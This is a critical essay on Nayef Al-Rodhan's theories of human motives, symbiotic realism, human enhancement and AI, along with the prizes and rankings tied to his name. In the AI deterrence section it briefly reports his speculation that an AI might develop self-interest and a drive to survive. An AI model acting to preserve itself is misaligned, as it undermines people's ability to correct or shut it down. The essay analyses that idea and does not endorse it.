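The list has changed over time. According to the table of contents in Sustainable History's *Emotional Amoral Egoism*, the 2008 edition had eight headings for human motivation: general self-interest; fear, pain and grief; ego, pride and reputation; pleasure; greed; individual inclinations; occasional reason; and "infrequent reflection and morality". Neither power nor permanency had a heading. The shorter list is easier to remember, but it leaves out reason, morality and fear, the emotion for which Al-Rodhan has the best brain evidence.

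He compares the five motives with a list in Bertrand Russell's 1950 Nobel lecture. Russell thought that once people had food and shelter, the desires that mattered most in politics were acquisitiveness, rivalry, vanity and love of power. Three of these closely match profit, pride and power. Russell reached his list without brain scans, and it isn't clear that they support Al-Rodhan's list over his. The brain's reward system responds to food, music, money, praise and much else. It can help explain why people pursue rewards in general, but it doesn't sort those rewards into five groups.

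### Dopamine and the pull of power

Al-Rodhan's account of power starts from research that links power to higher levels of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain's reward circuits. He argues that dopamine makes power feel good, so people who have some want more, much as a drug user wants another dose. Because losing power is painful, rulers with no limits on their power will do almost anything to keep it, even when the odds are against them and many people will die. Since such rulers can't be trusted to stop, Al-Rodhan wants others to be able to stop them through checks and balances, transparency and accountable institutions.

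He extended this argument in *On Power* (2021), a history and forecast of political power. Its central idea is that power is addictive for everyone, and he writes of an "addictive high much like cocaine or other drugs". His 2025 article adds psychological research that links power to overconfidence, self-centredness and less attention to other people's points of view.

The comparison with cocaine is too strong. Many ordinary pleasures involve dopamine without causing addiction, and some powerful people choose to retire. Nobody has scanned the brains of a good sample of dictators. Psychologists more often study power by asking volunteers to remember a time when they had power, which is very different from running a country.

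Al-Rodhan also describes dopamine as the source of pleasure. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, whose work he cited in 2025, separate "wanting" a reward from "liking" it, and have found that dopamine matters much more for wanting. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine stop seeking food but still seem to enjoy sugar when someone puts it in their mouths. The distinction would help his argument, because it could explain why a ruler clings to a position that no longer makes him happy.

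The political conclusion is sensible, but it doesn't depend on the brain research. People argued for limits on rulers long before anyone knew about dopamine, and Russell observed that experience of power increases the love of it. Al-Rodhan adds a possible mechanism for this. He is least convincing when he writes that the form of these institutions matters less than their substance. If rulers behave like addicts, it matters a great deal whether a court, a parliament or an election can remove them.

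### Symbiotic realism

Realism is one of the main theories of international relations. Realists start from anarchy, which here means that no authority stands above states to protect them. Each state has to look after itself, so it builds up its power. That frightens its neighbours, who do the same, and everyone may end up less safe. Realists call this the security dilemma.

In *Symbiotic Realism* (2007), a book in a series from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, Al-Rodhan kept realism's premise of anarchy among states and added three elements: the neurobiology of human nature, instant connectivity and interdependence. He thought realists had too narrow an idea of what people want. In his account, ego can produce a desire to dominate, but also a need to belong and to have a positive identity. How frightening a state is therefore depends on its neighbours' perceptions as well as its weapons.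 In OpenMind's *The Future of International Relations*, he uses this argument to explain why European states haven't formed an alliance against the much stronger United States.

He also counts many more actors than realists do. Besides states, his list includes corporations, international institutions, cultural groups and women, whom he lists separately because traditional theories overlook them. He calls the environment a "reactive actor" because it responds to human activity without intention. This broad list draws attention to things that realists often neglect, but the word "actor" explains less when it also applies to the climate, which can't choose a strategy as a company can.

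Al-Rodhan differs most from realists on cooperation. Suppose a trade agreement makes one country 5% richer and its neighbour 2% richer. Both gain in absolute terms, but the neighbour falls behind. A realist would expect the neighbour to worry that the richer country will spend its gains on weapons. Al-Rodhan calls such a relationship "symbiotic" and thinks both countries should welcome the agreement, because in a connected world one country's losses sooner or later hurt the others.

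Liberal theorists had long argued that states could gain together. Al-Rodhan says he differs from them because they assume that states are indifferent to other states' gains, whereas he thinks no state can safely ignore others' losses. His argument is persuasive for pandemics and financial crises, but less so for a small, poor country whose troubles hardly affect anyone else. And if he is right that frightened people care less about the future, their leaders may not be moved by harm twenty years away.

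Al-Rodhan keeps some elements of realism. openDemocracy's *Symbiotic realism and just power* describes his theory as realist because it still gives rational self-interest an important role.

By 2024, Al-Rodhan had replaced the four elements with seven forces, which Research Outreach's *Symbiotic Realism* (2024) lists as follows:

- disruptive technologies
- the changing role of non-state actors
- new strategic domains, such as cyberspace and outer space
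- "civilisational frontier risks", such as pandemics and climate change
- the use of economic interdependence as a weapon
- worsening historical and cultural divisions
- the predispositions of human nature, which influence the other six

The 2025 article has the same seven. Anarchy is still in the background, but the treatment of interdependence has changed. In the original theory, interdependence was mainly a reason for states to cooperate. The newer versions draw on the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who showed in 2019 how states that control financial or information networks can use them to coerce others. Al-Rodhan replies that such coercion destroys the trust on which long-term security depends. That may be true, but it is an argument about what states should do, and a state that controls a network may still prefer the short-term advantage.

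The list calls all seven forces "novel", which is an odd description of the last one, human nature. In Research Outreach's interview *Transdisciplinary philosophy* (2025), he changed that force to new knowledge about human predispositions and new ways to manipulate them. That makes more sense, but he returned to the earlier wording in the article published two months later. He also restated the theory in GCSP's *Symbiotic Realism* (2025), which begins with the decline of the post-Cold War order.

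### States are not brains

A state makes decisions through leaders, ministries, armies and sometimes voters, so it isn't obvious that findings about individual brains apply to it. Al-Rodhan acknowledges the problem in his 2025 article, citing the scholar Harald Edinger on the difficulty of "scaling up" emotions from people to states.

He defended his view in *How States Think* (Al-Rodhan, 2023), a review of the book of the same name by the political scientists John Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato. They argue that most states are rational most of the time. They call a state rational when its leaders rely on a credible theory of how the world works and reach their decisions through deliberation. A policy that is rational in this sense can still fail or be deeply immoral. They accept that emotions sometimes take over, but think this is rare.

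Al-Rodhan thinks it is common. He cites Elliot again to show that people need emotions to decide at all, and then turns to history. In 1940, Hitler made France sign its armistice in the railway carriage where Germany had signed in 1918. That choice is hard to explain without revenge and humiliation.

Neither example weakens Mearsheimer and Rosato's argument much. They themselves cite Damasio for the view that emotion and reason usually work together, so a leader with feelings can still be rational by their definition. The railway carriage shows that emotion shaped the ceremony, but not that it shaped the decision to invade France. To refute them, Al-Rodhan would need to show that emotion regularly leads governments to act without a credible theory or without proper discussion.

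His 2025 article gives a more detailed answer. Shared history, memorial days and national celebrations can give millions of people similar feelings at the same time, and those feelings can push a government to act. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, fear united Americans who usually disagreed. Fear can also distort leaders' own judgement in a crisis. Al-Rodhan cites research in which people struck first merely because an attack was possible, which would help explain why the security dilemma is so dangerous.

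This is a reasonable case for studying emotion in politics, but it doesn't justify his conclusion that states are emotional amoral egoists "because humans are". A group often behaves differently from its members, and institutions exist partly to ensure this. He also writes that group emotions are "irreducible to the individual experience". If so, we can't learn much about them from research on individual brains. And in his OpenMind chapter he says he doesn't treat states as unitary actors, which makes it harder to see who or what has the state's emotions.

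The examples have similar problems. As evidence that profit drives states, he cites research linking at least 40% of conflicts within states over sixty years to natural resources, but many of the people fighting in these conflicts are rebels. He explains Russia's invasion of Ukraine by power, pride and permanency, and points out that many commentators who relied on costs and benefits didn't expect it. Pride is a plausible part of the explanation, but if Russia had stayed out, a desire for permanency could have explained that equally well. The theory would be much stronger if he used it to predict what a state would do.

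### Reviews and endorsements

Neither *Emotional Amoral Egoism* nor *Symbiotic Realism* seems to have received many scholarly reviews. A blog, Society Reviews (2011), praised the 2008 book, saying that Al-Rodhan "eloquently" explained his approach. The praise that Vernon Press quotes for *On Power* comes from a news site, Emerging Europe.

Most of the other praise comes from endorsements, which publishers collect to sell books. Sustainable History quotes Theodor Winkler, a diplomat who directed another security centre in Geneva, calling *Symbiotic Realism* "masterly". The political theorist Michael Freeden endorsed the 2008 edition of *Emotional Amoral Egoism*, and the publisher reused his words for the 2021 edition but misspelled his name.

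The publisher's page for Al-Rodhan's *Emotional Amoral Egoism* also quotes Barry Smith, the director of the Institute of Philosophy in London, where Al-Rodhan has been a senior research fellow since 2020. Smith is therefore not an independent judge. He praises Al-Rodhan for bringing neuroscience into the discussion, but adds that "philosophers may take issue" with his theories of human nature, global governance and morality.

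The 2025 article has had more formal scrutiny. Three referees, from universities in Malaysia and South Korea and a war college in Colombia, reviewed it before publication. The journal classes it as "Hypothesis and Theory", which is fair because the article proposes a link between brains and states but doesn't test it.

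## The Geneva programme, the Oxford fellowship and the later books

Al-Rodhan joined the Geneva Centre for Security Policy in 2006 and has written nearly all his books since then. They cover security, history, outer space and, increasingly, technologies that could change or replace human abilities.

### The Geneva centre

The Swiss government set up GCSP in 1995. It grew out of a nine-month course for Swiss and foreign officials that Switzerland started after Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met near Geneva in 1985. Its governing council now includes the Canton of Geneva and 55 states, among them China, India, Pakistan and France. According to GCSP's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), 1,960 people from more than 130 countries took part in its seminars and workshops in 2025. Nearly two-thirds of its former students work for governments.

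GCSP spent about 16 million Swiss francs in 2025. About a quarter of its funding comes from third parties, including gifts from member states, and most of the rest presumably comes from Switzerland. The Swiss Federal Council sought 130 million francs over four years for GCSP and two sister organisations (*Federal Council requests continued support for the three Geneva centres*, 2022). GCSP's other donors include the United Nations, the European Union, private individuals and the Saudi foreign ministry. Al-Rodhan is himself Saudi. The annual accounts don't divide donations by department, so they don't show whether the Saudi money supports his.

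His unit was once called the Centre for the Geopolitics of Globalization and Transnational Security, the name in his Small Wars Journal author note. By 2015 it was the Geopolitics and Global Futures Programme. GCSP's *Prof. Nayef Al-Rodhan* now describes it as a department with him as director, though the latest annual report still calls it a programme.

A 2015 GCSP fact sheet lists the programme's two main activities as research and publications, and events such as lectures, seminars and "VIP lunches". Three of its five research themes are almost word for word the titles of Al-Rodhan's books: the five dimensions of global security, emerging strategic technologies and the meta-geopolitics of outer space. He also writes about the other two, new theories of how states relate to one another and the use of brain science in that field, so the programme's research agenda is hard to separate from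 his own. GCSP republishes many of his essays with a note that the views are the author's and not necessarily the centre's.

The unit also helps run a prize for new ideas in peace and security, which drew 196 applications in 2025. The winner, Benjamin Guyot, received two months of support for Spacetalk, a project to help satellite operators coordinate traffic in orbit.

### Oxford, London and the World Economic Forum

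St Antony's is an Oxford college for graduate students that specialises in international relations and the study of world regions. According to Sustainable History, Al-Rodhan joined as a Senior Member in 2009 and became an Honorary Fellow in 2014. Some profiles merge the two, including Wikipedia's German-language article *Nayef R. F. Al-Rodhan*, which lists him as an Honorary Fellow from 2009. The Small Wars Journal note supports the later date for the fellowship, because it mentions a book from 2009 but still describes him as a Senior Member.

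Oxford colleges award honorary fellowships as a mark of esteem, usually for life. Honorary fellows normally have no salary, teaching duties or vote in running the college. Al-Rodhan's election shows that a college with expertise in his subject thought well of him. It didn't make him an Oxford professor, and it doesn't mean that Oxford's philosophers or political scientists have endorsed his theories.

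His research fellowship at the University of London's Institute of Philosophy, which began in 2020, is the post closest to his philosophical work. In the same year he joined the World Economic Forum's Global Future Council on Frontier Risks. The Forum, which organises the annual Davos meeting, invites experts onto these councils for limited terms to discuss a subject and advise the Forum on it. Members keep their ordinary jobs and have no power to make policy. Al-Rodhan also reports serving on earlier councils for more than a decade, which is possible because the Forum created the first ones in 2008.

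### Security, history and outer space

In *The Five Dimensions of Global Security* (2007), Al-Rodhan argues that governments should think about five kinds of security: human, environmental, national, transnational and transcultural. Transcultural security concerns relations between cultures. He also proposes a "multi-sum security principle", according to which no state or culture can be secure for long unless others are also secure and treated justly.

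The political scientist Barry Buzan had divided security into five sectors in the 1980s, and the United Nations had promoted "human security" since 1994, so the broad approach wasn't new. Al-Rodhan's main additions were culture and the emphasis on justice. A common objection to such theories is that a government can't set priorities if every problem is a security problem, but he has kept to the approach. GCSP's *Unlocking Human Capacity for Equitable Peace in an Anarchic and Hierarchical World*, from September 2025, discusses whether disinformation and unmet dignity needs could now be greater threats than rival armies.

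The idea of dignity needs comes from *Sustainable History and the Dignity of Man* (2009), which Al-Rodhan revised in 2022 as *Sustainable History and Human Dignity*. He rejects the political scientist Francis Fukuyama's suggestion that history might be heading towards liberal democracy as its final form of government. In his view, societies last when their governments balance three human traits (emotionality, amorality and egoism) against nine needs: reason, security, human rights, accountability, transparency, justice, opportunity, innovation and inclusiveness.

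Al-Rodhan's idea of dignity includes recognition and equal worth as well as freedom from humiliation, and he expects people to cooperate more readily when they have recognition and equal worth. Dignity is a sensible test of a government, but the nine needs can conflict. A state may keep secrets for security, for example, and become less transparent. Al-Rodhan has proposed a dignity scale for comparing governments, and anyone who built one would have to decide how much transparency to give up for a given amount of security.

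The same book contains his "ocean model of civilization", which compares humanity to an ocean fed by many rivers, each a culture that has added something to the whole. *The Role of the Arab-Islamic World in the Rise of the West* (2012), which he edited, applies this idea to Arab-Islamic influence on Europe. Scholars writing in Arabic preserved and extended Greek learning, and Latin translations of their work on medicine, mathematics and astronomy later reached European universities. One of these scholars was Al-Zahrawi, the surgeon Al-Rodhan had written about in 1986. Historians widely accept that Europe borrowed a great deal, but how much this explains the rise of the West is less clear, because Europe became much richer and more powerful than other regions only centuries later.

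Al-Rodhan set out his method for judging state power in *Neo-statecraft and Meta-Geopolitics* (2009). Traditional geopolitics concentrates on location, resources and armies. His version, meta-geopolitics, examines seven capacities: social and health conditions, domestic politics, the economy, the environment, science and human potential, the military, and diplomacy. The list helps analysts avoid judging a country by its army alone. But it provides no way to weigh a strong army against a failing health system, so two analysts using it could disagree about which state is more powerful.

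*Meta-Geopolitics of Outer Space* (2012) applies the seven capacities to space programmes. Al-Rodhan's central claim is that if space becomes unsafe, it will be unsafe for everyone, whoever caused the danger. In *How States Act (and Feel)* (2025), published in The Globalist, he recommends ending anti-satellite weapons tests, making satellites more secure, setting rules for private companies and managing orbital traffic better.

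Debris is the best argument for this view. When Russia destroyed one of its own satellites in a 2021 test, the crew of the International Space Station, including two Russian cosmonauts, had to take shelter. In February 2022, by contrast, hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe without creating any debris. Western governments blamed Russia. Al-Rodhan cites attacks on space systems during the war in Ukraine as a sign of shared danger, but they also show that a state can make space less safe for its enemies without suffering much itself.

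### Human enhancement

Al-Rodhan's writing on AI and human enhancement starts with *The Politics of Emerging Strategic Technologies: Implications for Geopolitics, Human Enhancement and Human Destiny* (2011). The book examines how new technologies affect both competition between states and human beings themselves, subjects that specialists often treat separately. A country that leads in computing, biotechnology or new materials may gain power over others, and a drug or implant developed for patients could also make healthy people stronger, calmer or more alert. Al-Rodhan wants governments to regulate such technologies before they are widespread.

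Combining the two subjects makes enhancement harder to control. A government might have doubts about altering its soldiers' brains but do it anyway because it thinks a rival will. Parents, students and employers could face similar pressure on a smaller scale.

He came back to enhancement in two 2019 essays, *Neurophilosophy and Transhumanism* and *The Runaway Train of Cognitive Enhancement*. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. His website lists both essays under "Inevitable Transhumanism". He thinks it is inevitable because, under his theory of the Neuro P5, people will want enhancement whatever the risks, since it could bring them power, profit, pleasure, pride and a longer life.

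The demand is real, but "inevitable" is too strong. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, and a year later a court sent him to prison. His case supports Al-Rodhan's belief that someone will always try, but it also shows that a state can punish a researcher who goes too far. It is less clear whether such limits would survive if the technology became cheap and safe.

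In 2022 the journal *Metaphilosophy* published his article on neuro-techno-philosophy, his name for the study of how technologies that alter or rival the brain change philosophical and political questions. Neurophilosophy relies on facts about the brain. If technology can change those facts, human nature is no longer a fixed starting point. Small examples already exist. Some Parkinson's drugs imitate dopamine, and a minority of patients who take them start to gamble compulsively.

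This is one of his more interesting ideas. If the five motives depend on brain chemistry, and people learn to alter that chemistry, his own theories of human nature and of states may stop being true.

He worries most that armies may soon be able to control their soldiers' emotions, because soldiers with less empathy would be more likely to torture prisoners or kill civilians. But he has also argued that fear makes people behave worse, so a drug that reduced fear might prevent some atrocities. The effect would depend on which emotions the army changed.

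He asks a good question about who would be responsible if an enhanced soldier went out of control: the soldier, the commander, the policymaker, the engineer or the medical team. But he goes too far in claiming that these technologies fall outside the existing laws of war. Deliberately killing civilians is a war crime whatever drugs the soldier has taken, and a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires the states that joined it to check whether new weapons and methods of warfare are legal.

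### Artificial intelligence

Al-Rodhan was writing regularly about AI by 2015. According to the article list on Sustainable History, he argued in April that governments should regulate it carefully because of its possible effects on security and "human existence". In August, *Foreign Affairs* published his essay on teaching robots right and wrong. That year he also wrote about quantum computing, nanotechnology, drugs that improve thinking, and hypersonic missiles. Covering so many subjects helped him notice connections between technologies but left little room for technical detail.

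In 2018 he wrote about what an artificial agent would need in order to have rights. His 2024 essay *Sentience, Safe AI and The Future of Philosophy* considered both whether a machine could have experiences and how to make AI safe. These questions need separate answers, because a machine's ability to feel or suffer might not determine whether it is dangerous.

The Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of political and military leaders, published Al-Rodhan's *We Need A TransDisciplinary Coalition To Create Responsible AI* in February 2025. In an essay in Oxford Public Philosophy, apparently one he lists for March 2025, he argues that international agreements on rights may not be enough to protect people from AI, since some members of the United Nations still practise torture. He therefore wants a coalition of experts from different fields to work on the ethical, social and political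 effects of new technology.

That conclusion is weak. If governments ignore treaties they have signed, they can ignore a group of philosophers and engineers even more easily. Such a group could help governments write better rules, but somebody would still have to enforce them.

In December 2025 he introduced the term HURAQUS in GCSP's *Homo HURAQUS 2050* (2025), short for humanoid robotics, AI superintelligence, quantum intelligence and synthetic biology. He expects these technologies to combine and amplify one another's risks. He also suggests that some AI systems may develop a continuous sense of self or something like experience, and asks what people would then owe them. He wants the nine dignity needs to guide how governments manage the change. It isn't clear how needs such as human rights would apply to a machine, and he leaves open what dignity would mean if it were no longer only human.

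The meaning of "Homo HURAQUS" keeps changing. In December, it meant both a hybrid being that might succeed humans and a "conceptual marker" for the direction of technology. GCSP's *Homo HURAQUS 2050 and the Disruptive Techno-Convergence Era* (2026) calls it a "likely rival to Homo sapiens". By May 2026, Al-Rodhan was using it for a "strategic environment". A rival species and a dangerous military situation would need very different responses.

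### AI and deterrence

*The Uncertain Future of Deterrence*, published in The Globalist in May 2026, contains his most developed argument about AI. Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker fear the response. According to Al-Rodhan, it works only if a state can tell who attacked it and its leaders have time to think. During the Cold War, fear of destruction made leaders hesitate because their wish to survive was stronger than their wish for power.

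Al-Rodhan thinks new technology weakens deterrence in three ways. Attacks may be hard to detect, because an engineered disease could look natural for weeks or months and a quantum computer might break into coded messages without anyone noticing. Fighting may also become so fast, with machines reacting in milliseconds, that leaders have no time to be afraid. Finally, machines don't fear death, so threats can't restrain them.

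The argument about speed is the most persuasive. If two automated defence systems misread each other, they could turn a small incident into a serious one before anyone intervened. The argument about fear is weaker, because people still decide whether to build these systems and how much freedom to give them. A leader who expects to die in the resulting war has a strong reason to keep control. Al-Rodhan partly accepts this when he writes that the main danger is people deploying machines faster than they can control them. He had also suggested in December that an AI might develop self-interest and a basic idea of survival, in which case threats might deter it.

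His recommendations include international agreements on autonomous weapons, norms for cyber and quantum operations, stronger controls on biological risks, and more human oversight. They follow from his view that power, pride and the drive to survive push each state to adopt fast weapons before its rivals do. He therefore doesn't expect any state to hold back alone. But the same motives make states reluctant to sign agreements and tempted to cheat on them. He admits that cooperation will be "profoundly difficult" but doesn't explain why states would choose it.

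He comes closer to an explanation in an undated passage in Sustainable History's *Quotes & Aphorisms*, which recommends "near-parity" in AI. By this he means that rival states should each be able to assess risks, check the other's behaviour and respond to harm, even if their systems aren't equal. He also proposes crisis hotlines, incident reports and safeguards against automatic escalation. These proposals are more practical than a general appeal for trust, because a state can want them for selfish reasons. But getting to near-parity could be dangerous, since the weaker side would have to catch up and the stronger side might try to stop it.

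He is still adding to this work. Sustainable History's *Geostrategy and Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* lists his essay on AI and outer space in the magazine *Engelsberg Ideas* from March 2026.

### Prizes in his name

Two British institutions have awarded book prizes named after Al-Rodhan. The British Academy, the national academy for the humanities and social sciences, launched the Nayef Al-Rodhan Prize for Global Cultural Understanding with him in 2013. He explains in the Academy's *History of the prize* that he wanted to reduce mistrust between cultures and show how much they have borrowed from one another, the same idea as in his ocean model.

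The prize was worth £25,000 a year, and the British Academy (2018) said that he founded and "generously" sponsored it. Winners included Karen Armstrong, Neil MacGregor, Timothy Garton Ash and Kapka Kassabova. Toby Green won in 2019 for a history of West Africa. Rushton (2020) reported in *Yale professor wins £25,000 British Academy book prize* that Hazel Carby won in 2020 for *Imperial Intimacies*, which the judges chose from more than 100 entries. The Academy has since renamed it the British Academy Book Prize.

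In 2023 the Royal Institute of Philosophy, a charity that promotes philosophy to the public, started a £20,000 annual prize in his name for original philosophical research that crosses academic boundaries. Royal Institute of Philosophy's *Nayef Al-Rodhan International Book Prize* lists three winners:

| Year | Winner | Book |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Amia Srinivasan | *The Right to Sex* |
| 2024 | Mazviita Chirimuuta | *The Brain Abstracted* |
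| 2025 | Jonathan Birch | *The Edge of Sentience* |

The Institute has also announced a longlist for 2026. The entry rules, in the Royal Institute of Philosophy's *Nayef Al-Rodhan Book Prize 2026*, include categories for the future of humanity, disruptive technologies and human nature, which closely match Al-Rodhan's interests. He may well fund the prize, since he sponsored the earlier one, but the rules don't name a funder and the Institute's account of the prize doesn't confirm this.

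The 2024 result is good evidence that the judges decide independently, because they gave a neurophilosopher's prize to a book that casts doubt on his field. According to the University of Edinburgh, Chirimuuta argues that the brain is so complex that neuroscience has captured only partial truths and that "neurophilosophy" is unlikely to succeed.

Sustainable History lists the Royal Institute's prize under "Awards and Recognition", but Al-Rodhan did not win it. That prize and the British Academy's are named after him and have gone to other people's books, some of them excellent. He helped fund the British Academy's. The two prizes are better evidence of his generosity and connections than of what philosophers think of his work.

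### The rankings

His profiles cite three rankings: the 30 most influential neuroscientists in the world (2014), the top 100 geostrategists (2017) and the top 50 researchers who could shape politics and policy in this century (2022). Neither GCSP nor Sustainable History names the organisations that compiled them or describes their methods. Sustainable History also describes the second list differently, as a ranking of "geopolitics experts".

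The 2014 ranking is the hardest to interpret, because by then Al-Rodhan had worked mainly on philosophy and international relations for twelve years, and his best-documented neuroscience papers were more than twenty years old. The compilers may have counted his books about the brain and politics, or they may have asked the public to vote. Without knowing who compiled the rankings and what criteria they used, readers can infer very little from them about his standing in any of the three fields.
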